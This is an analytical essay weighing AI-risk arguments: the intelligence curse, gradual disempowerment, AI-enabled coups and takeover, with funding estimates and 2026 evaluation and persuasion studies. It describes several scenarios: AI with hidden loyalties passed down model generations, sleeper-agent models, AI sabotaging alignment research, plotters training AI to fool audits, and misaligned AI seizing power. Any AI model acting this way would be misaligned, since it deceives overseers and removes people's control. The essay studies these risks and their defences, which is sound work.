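Laine, who also wrote this reply, agreed that economic incentives often take a long time to change societies. They work through selection pressure, in which states and companies that make good use of a new technology displace those that don't. One example in the essays is ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could have bronze weapons, and they dominated. Iron later let rulers arm much larger armies, and power spread more widely.

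In the *Intelligence Curse* thread, Laine gave three reasons why selection could be much faster with AI. When technology changes quickly, organisations that fail to adapt fall behind sooner. Crises can bring on changes that have been building for years, as when the world wars rapidly reshaped industrial states. And leaders who foresee what will succeed in competition can adopt it before a rival beats them, and AI will help them do so.

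The critic replied that all three reasons apply at least as strongly to coups, propaganda and lobbying. The critic considered two strategies defensible. Safety researchers could accept these social risks and concentrate on alignment, or work on the social risks most likely to cause disaster. Neither would give priority to the loss of economic power.

The critic has the stronger argument on speed. Laine, who posts as L Rudolf L, showed that economic displacement could happen soon enough to matter, but if AI accelerates everything, the order of the dangers stays the same. His argument also depends on how far competition explains why modern states treat their citizens well. He later listed this among the big questions left open by his earlier essay on AI and capital.

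Laine also argued that coups and lobbying become easier and more effective once people have lost their economic role, a point the critic's reply didn't address. At present, a general strike can stop a usurper from governing. If AI runs the power stations, ports and tax offices, a strike changes very little. Economic displacement is then one of the causes of acute risk, so a funder who ranks coups first has a reason to care about jobs as well. One of the "Gradual Disempowerment" authors had made the same kind of claim about AI takeover. Laine did concede that propaganda was a different problem, which the essays addressed only in passing.

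This challenges the critic's ranking but doesn't reverse it. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), leaders could replace military and government personnel with AI systems loyal only to them. That could happen while most people still had jobs, and a strike would then be one of the few remaining checks. Keeping people employed would preserve that check, but preventing officials from acquiring loyal AI soldiers might reduce the risk more directly and at lower cost. Nobody in the thread compared the two approaches.

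A commenter later pointed out to Laine that would-be tyrants need soldiers as well as workers. Even if everyone owned an equal share of the AI economy, the commenter argued, a military of AI systems would still have to take orders from someone. Laine agreed that this was "perhaps importance-weighted the most cursed problem in the world right now". He suggested, for example, replacing the national military with 3,000 county-level ones, but any such arrangement would also have to survive competition from more centralised rivals. If the commenter is right, spreading the wealth from AI would not be enough to prevent the intelligence curse, and some of the money meant for that purpose should go toward deciding who can command AI armies, which is close to the priority the critic had wanted.

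## Late 2025 and 2026: weighing slow disempowerment against coups and takeover

The research organisation Forethought had already made the command of AI armies a central concern of its report on coups, published in the same month as "The Intelligence Curse". Tom Davidson, one of the report's three authors, later reviewed "Gradual Disempowerment" and judged the danger unique to gradual disempowerment to be much less likely than a coup or a takeover.

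### How an AI-enabled coup would work

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe several ways AI could replace the human supporters a coup has always needed. A head of state might demand that military AI systems put the leader's commands above the law, which they call singular loyalty. Competition with other countries could rush those systems into service.

Secret loyalty would be harder to catch. The head of an AI company could tell its AI workforce to give the next generation of models a hidden allegiance. Those models would do the same to their successors, until models with that allegiance controlled military robots that had passed every security test. Researchers have already built "sleeper agent" models that hide a goal until they can act on it.

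A few executives or officials could also keep the best systems for themselves. If AI automates AI research, the leading company may pull far ahead, and its leaders could set millions of copies of its AI to work on weapons, hacking and political strategy. They might not need to defeat a whole army, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when other forces stayed out of the way.

All this requires AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025, but it doesn't require developers to solve alignment. A plotter whose AI is secretly misaligned might seize power and then lose it to the AI.

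The paper proposes rules requiring AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and security that even senior executives can't get around. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person can direct enough of it to seize power. It argues that such measures could make the risk very low if work starts at once, but admits that a determined leader could undo some of them. Still, a company or a defence ministry could adopt most of them now. Laine is probably right that economic irrelevance makes coups easier, but none of these measures has to wait for economic reform.

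### Davidson's review and the replies

Davidson thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either require misaligned AI or leave some humans in power. He can imagine everyone losing power even if developers solve alignment, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

He agrees that people will lose their wages, but argues that the income would go to the owners of capital, who by default are human and could have AI systems invest for them. If AI systems earned wages too, people could make more of them so cheaply that those wages would fall towards the cost of running the hardware, and governments could tax whatever was left. Humans would still own the wealth, though only a small fraction of them would hold it.

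Kulveit answered that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. Davidson asked why that would matter more than it does today. Duvenaud, standing in for Kulveit, replied that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. He also noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. This second point gives his side little support, because the same rules would stop most AI systems from investing, and the gains would go to the few humans with access.

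On culture, Davidson expected people with money to decide what AI produces, since they would be paying for it. Kulveit thought this took people's preferences as given, when culture does much to create them. He gave the example of political Twitter accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no money, which he thought influenced even Elon Musk. Davidson pointed out that humans would own the AI systems that make culture. But as Duvenaud said, those owners would often be companies competing for clicks. Human ownership offers little protection if every owner profits from the same low-quality content. Kulveit and Duvenaud have the better argument here, although a worse culture would not by itself amount to a permanent loss of control.

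They disagreed most about the state. Davidson counted only dozens of people at the top of the leading governments and AI companies. Greenblatt had argued that truthful AI advisers would warn such people before they lost power, and Davidson thought a group that small should then be able to make a deal. At worst, in his view, they could wait in a bunker while their AI systems competed, and collect the gains later.

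Krueger could easily see how such people could lose power, because some would knowingly accept a bad bargain in which they get a hundred years of wealth and power and their AI then does as it pleases. Others would then have to grab power in the short term to have any later. Davidson thought this story needed misaligned AI, since an aligned system would keep serving its owner's wishes. Krueger disagreed, but said his deeper worry was that safe systems would perform far worse than unsafe ones, so people who knew how to align AI would choose not to. That could well happen, but it would put misaligned AI in charge, which Davidson had said the convincing versions require.

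Kulveit doubted that formal power would stay real. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. Kings once had a large say in those taxes and spent the money, but now they have almost no say. One commenter objected that kings had not lost their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded after opposing Parliament, James II lost his throne, and Louis XVI was also beheaded. The commenter saw the real parallel as an AI that takes some countries by force while the others surrender, which is close to an ordinary AI takeover.

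The commenter conceded that ideas had also mattered. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, perhaps because no defender of the aristocracy was as witty. AI would end that shortage of witty writing, so even if pro-human groups paid for only 1 percent of AI-made content, theirs might be about as entertaining as the rest. The history supports Kulveit in that a title can outlast the power behind it, but it is poor evidence for a loss of power that nobody planned, since parliaments and rebels wanted the king's power and fought for it.

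Some of the disagreement was about what "aligned" means. Kulveit meant AI that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts among those wants tolerably well, and he thought such AI could still lead to gradual disempowerment. Davidson said that in such a world he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI. Another commenter pointed out that if AI is that well aligned, power-seeking shouldn't be much of a problem either.

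Davidson's ratio also leaves out the version he found most distinctive, in which AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. He sketched a world of about 20 leading AI companies whose customers prefer systems that flatter them. To compete, people have to use AI that diverts more than 99 percent of the value it creates to its own ends, and they come to think this is fine. He called the story coherent but doubted that AI would stay misaligned without seeking power, because people could put millions of AI systems to work on alignment research. Those systems would either largely solve alignment or sabotage the work, which would be a form of power-seeking. He allowed that alignment might instead get harder as AI and its work grow more complex.

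Krueger objected that Davidson's standard was too high, since a threat can deserve attention without being as likely as a coup. Davidson agreed and softened his wording, but a funder with a limited budget still has to compare the threats.

Davidson also made an argument about timing that could persuade someone who rejects his view of the odds. By the time a takeover or coup is visible, it may be too late to resist. Gradual disempowerment can be studied as it happens, with help from better AI, so he would leave most of the work on it until then. Critics answer that foresight isn't enough when everyone gains by carrying on. One cited climate change, where clear scientific warnings have not produced enough coordinated action.

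Hadshar's concern about public understanding is a bigger problem for the argument from timing, because waiting is only safe if people can still recognise the threat when it arrives. In *New 80k problem profile*, which introduces her 80,000 Hours article on power concentration, she suggests that people could lose the ability to make sense of events quite early, and would then probably lose every other contest too.

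### Who ends up with power, and whether anyone planned it

Hadshar has also sorted these dangers with a two-by-two grid. One axis is whether humans or AI systems end up with the power, and the other is whether anyone sought it. With the threats discussed so far filled in, it looks like this:

| | Humans hold the power | AI holds the power |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone seeks it** | AI-enabled coup | Acute AI takeover |
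| **Nobody plans it** | Intelligence curse | Gradual disempowerment |

She treats both axes as matters of degree and expects most real cases to be mixed. She thinks whether anyone sought power matters more than how fast power shifted. In her view, power need not end up in few hands, since it could pass to many AI systems, none of which dominates.

In the same introduction, Hadshar says she wishes people better understood the relative importance of power grabs, gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse. Because their relative importance is unknown, she is drawn to measures that would help against all three. Her leading candidate is transparency about who is using which AI capabilities, and with how much computing power. She also wants more work on how AI could damage public understanding, because she found surprisingly little analysis of it. Transparency would help most against a plot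 or a hidden loyalty. It would help less when a society openly hands over its decisions because that is cheaper, so work on public understanding is the better candidate for the bottom row of the grid.

The grid helps explain why estimates seem to conflict so much. A commenter on LessWrong put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy at about 40 percent, and that of a direct AI takeover at about 10 percent after measures such as AI control. That looks like a ratio of four to one in favour of the slow danger, whereas Davidson's seemed to be ten to one against it.

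But the commenter's 40 percent includes worlds in which some humans keep power, which Davidson's ratio leaves out. Suppose that 39 of the 40 points belong to worlds ruled by a few people and one to worlds in which no human has power. Someone could then accept the commenter's estimate and still agree with Davidson that universal disempowerment is ten times less likely than takeover. Which danger is larger would depend largely on how they classify power concentration. Counting it as gradual disempowerment makes the slow danger far larger than takeover, while grouping it with coups leaves the slow danger only one of the 40 points.

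When deciding what to fund, it makes more sense to split power concentration by cause. Audits for secret loyalties won't help citizens whose government neglects them because it no longer needs their taxes, and a public fund that owns shares in AI companies won't stop a general from staging a coup with loyal drones.

### What advisers and funders put first

In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (June 2025), the careers adviser 80,000 Hours placed AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its ranking and suggested that work on them might be even more important than work on AI takeover. It listed gradual disempowerment among its "emerging" challenges, which it considered more speculative. When Small Wars Journal reprinted the list in January 2026, power-seeking AI ranked first, extreme power concentration second and engineered pandemics third. In March, 80,000 Hours still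 placed gradual disempowerment in a lower group, alongside the moral status of digital minds and the governance of space.

80,000 Hours gives the problem its "highest priority" rating in *Extreme power concentration*, but in its profile of gradual disempowerment it says it is very uncertain how likely the scenarios are and mainly calls for more research. However, its account of power concentration includes governments that lose their economic reason to serve the public, and citizens who can no longer tell what is going on. Power concentration, the second-ranked problem, therefore already covers much of what worried Kulveit and colleagues, provided that a few humans end up in power.

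*How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, also by 80,000 Hours, estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and only tens on many other AI risks. 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration, not all of them full-time. As of September 2025, it knew of only one public round of grants for this work, worth $4 million, although more money was available privately. Even so, it advised most people to keep the problem in mind and not yet work on it directly. Clumsy efforts could give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or strengthen one contender by weakening another.

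An employee of Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, was less cautious. Commenting on Hadshar's introduction, this person rated extreme power concentration as at least as great a risk as AI takeover, and hoped that ten times as many people would be usefully working on it by 2027. The employee expected the first 50 or so to have a rough time because so much of the basic thinking remained to be done. This is one employee's opinion, not the funder's policy. It also isn't wholly independent of the careers advice, since Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours.

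### A worked example

Ten more people would change a field of 20 much more than a field of 1,000. Suppose that doubling the number of people working on any of these problems would cut its risk by a tenth, and that smaller increases would help in proportion. The table shows what ten more people would achieve. Every figure is illustrative, although the field sizes roughly follow 80,000 Hours and the chances follow Davidson's ratio.

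| | Acute AI takeover | Extreme power concentration | Universal disempowerment despite aligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of happening | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Share of the future's value lost | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| People working on it now | 1,000 | 40 | 20 |
| Growth from ten more people | 1% | 25% | 50% |
| Share of the benefit lost by waiting | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Value saved by acting now, in parts per 10,000 | 1 | 12.5 | 2.5 |

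For takeover, the product is 10% × 100% × 10% × 1% × 100%, or one part in 10,000. Universal disempowerment scores higher because so few people work on it, even though it is a tenth as likely and half of the work could wait.

The advantage is fragile. If nobody knows what to do about universal disempowerment, doubling the field might remove only 2 percent of the risk, and the result would fall from 2.5 to 0.5. One of Davidson's colleagues at Forethought doubted the value of such work because it seemed particularly hard to steer history away from these outcomes. The advantage would also shrink as the field grew. Once 50 people worked on universal disempowerment, ten more people would achieve no more there than on takeover. For power concentration, that point would come at about 500. With these numbers, Davidson's odds are compatible with adding a few dozen people to the work on gradual disempowerment,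 but not with moving hundreds into it.

Severity is just as uncertain. Some people think rule by a few humans would be only a tenth as bad as AI takeover. That would cut the figure for power concentration from 12.5 to 2.5, still above the figure for takeover. One critic argued that this view would also make a human coup desirable if the coup ended the race between developers and so prevented something worse. Davidson's side replied that the chance of total power makes the race fiercer, and that a plotter would take reckless steps, such as training AI to fool audits. Alignment audits and better security reduce the risk of both coups and takeover, so a funder who is unsure about severity has good reason to fund them first.

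### Evidence from 2026

The table is based on the assumption that work on takeover can't wait, which recent assessments of AI models support. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July 2026. The reviewers, who work for the evaluation group METR, thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Safety that depends on limited capabilities lasts only until the models improve. However, the review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. A judgement about one company's models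 in one month is also weak evidence about the chance of an eventual takeover.

The models may be improving quickly. In November, with much better access to Anthropic's data, METR reviewed the company's account of the risks from automated AI research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Automated research also matters for coups, because it might let one company pull far ahead of everyone else. METR's finding doesn't show that Anthropic has such a lead, and it isn't evidence about whether anyone would abuse one.

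Evidence on AI persuasion bears on the slower dangers. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 18,978 conversations, AI systems were better than champion debaters and professional canvassers at changing people's minds. The advantage seemed to come from how much information the AI could produce and how fast. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) found no sign of comparable effects outside such studies.

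An experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, suggests a reason. They gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points, but a chatbot can't force people to stay in a conversation like that.

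This is good news for elections in the near future, and it weakens the idea that covert chatbots could soon change a whole public's opinions. It is weaker evidence against the cultural argument of Kulveit and colleagues, which concerns many years of dependence on AI with few other sources left, because the participants still had newspapers, friends and the other sources that had shaped their opinions.
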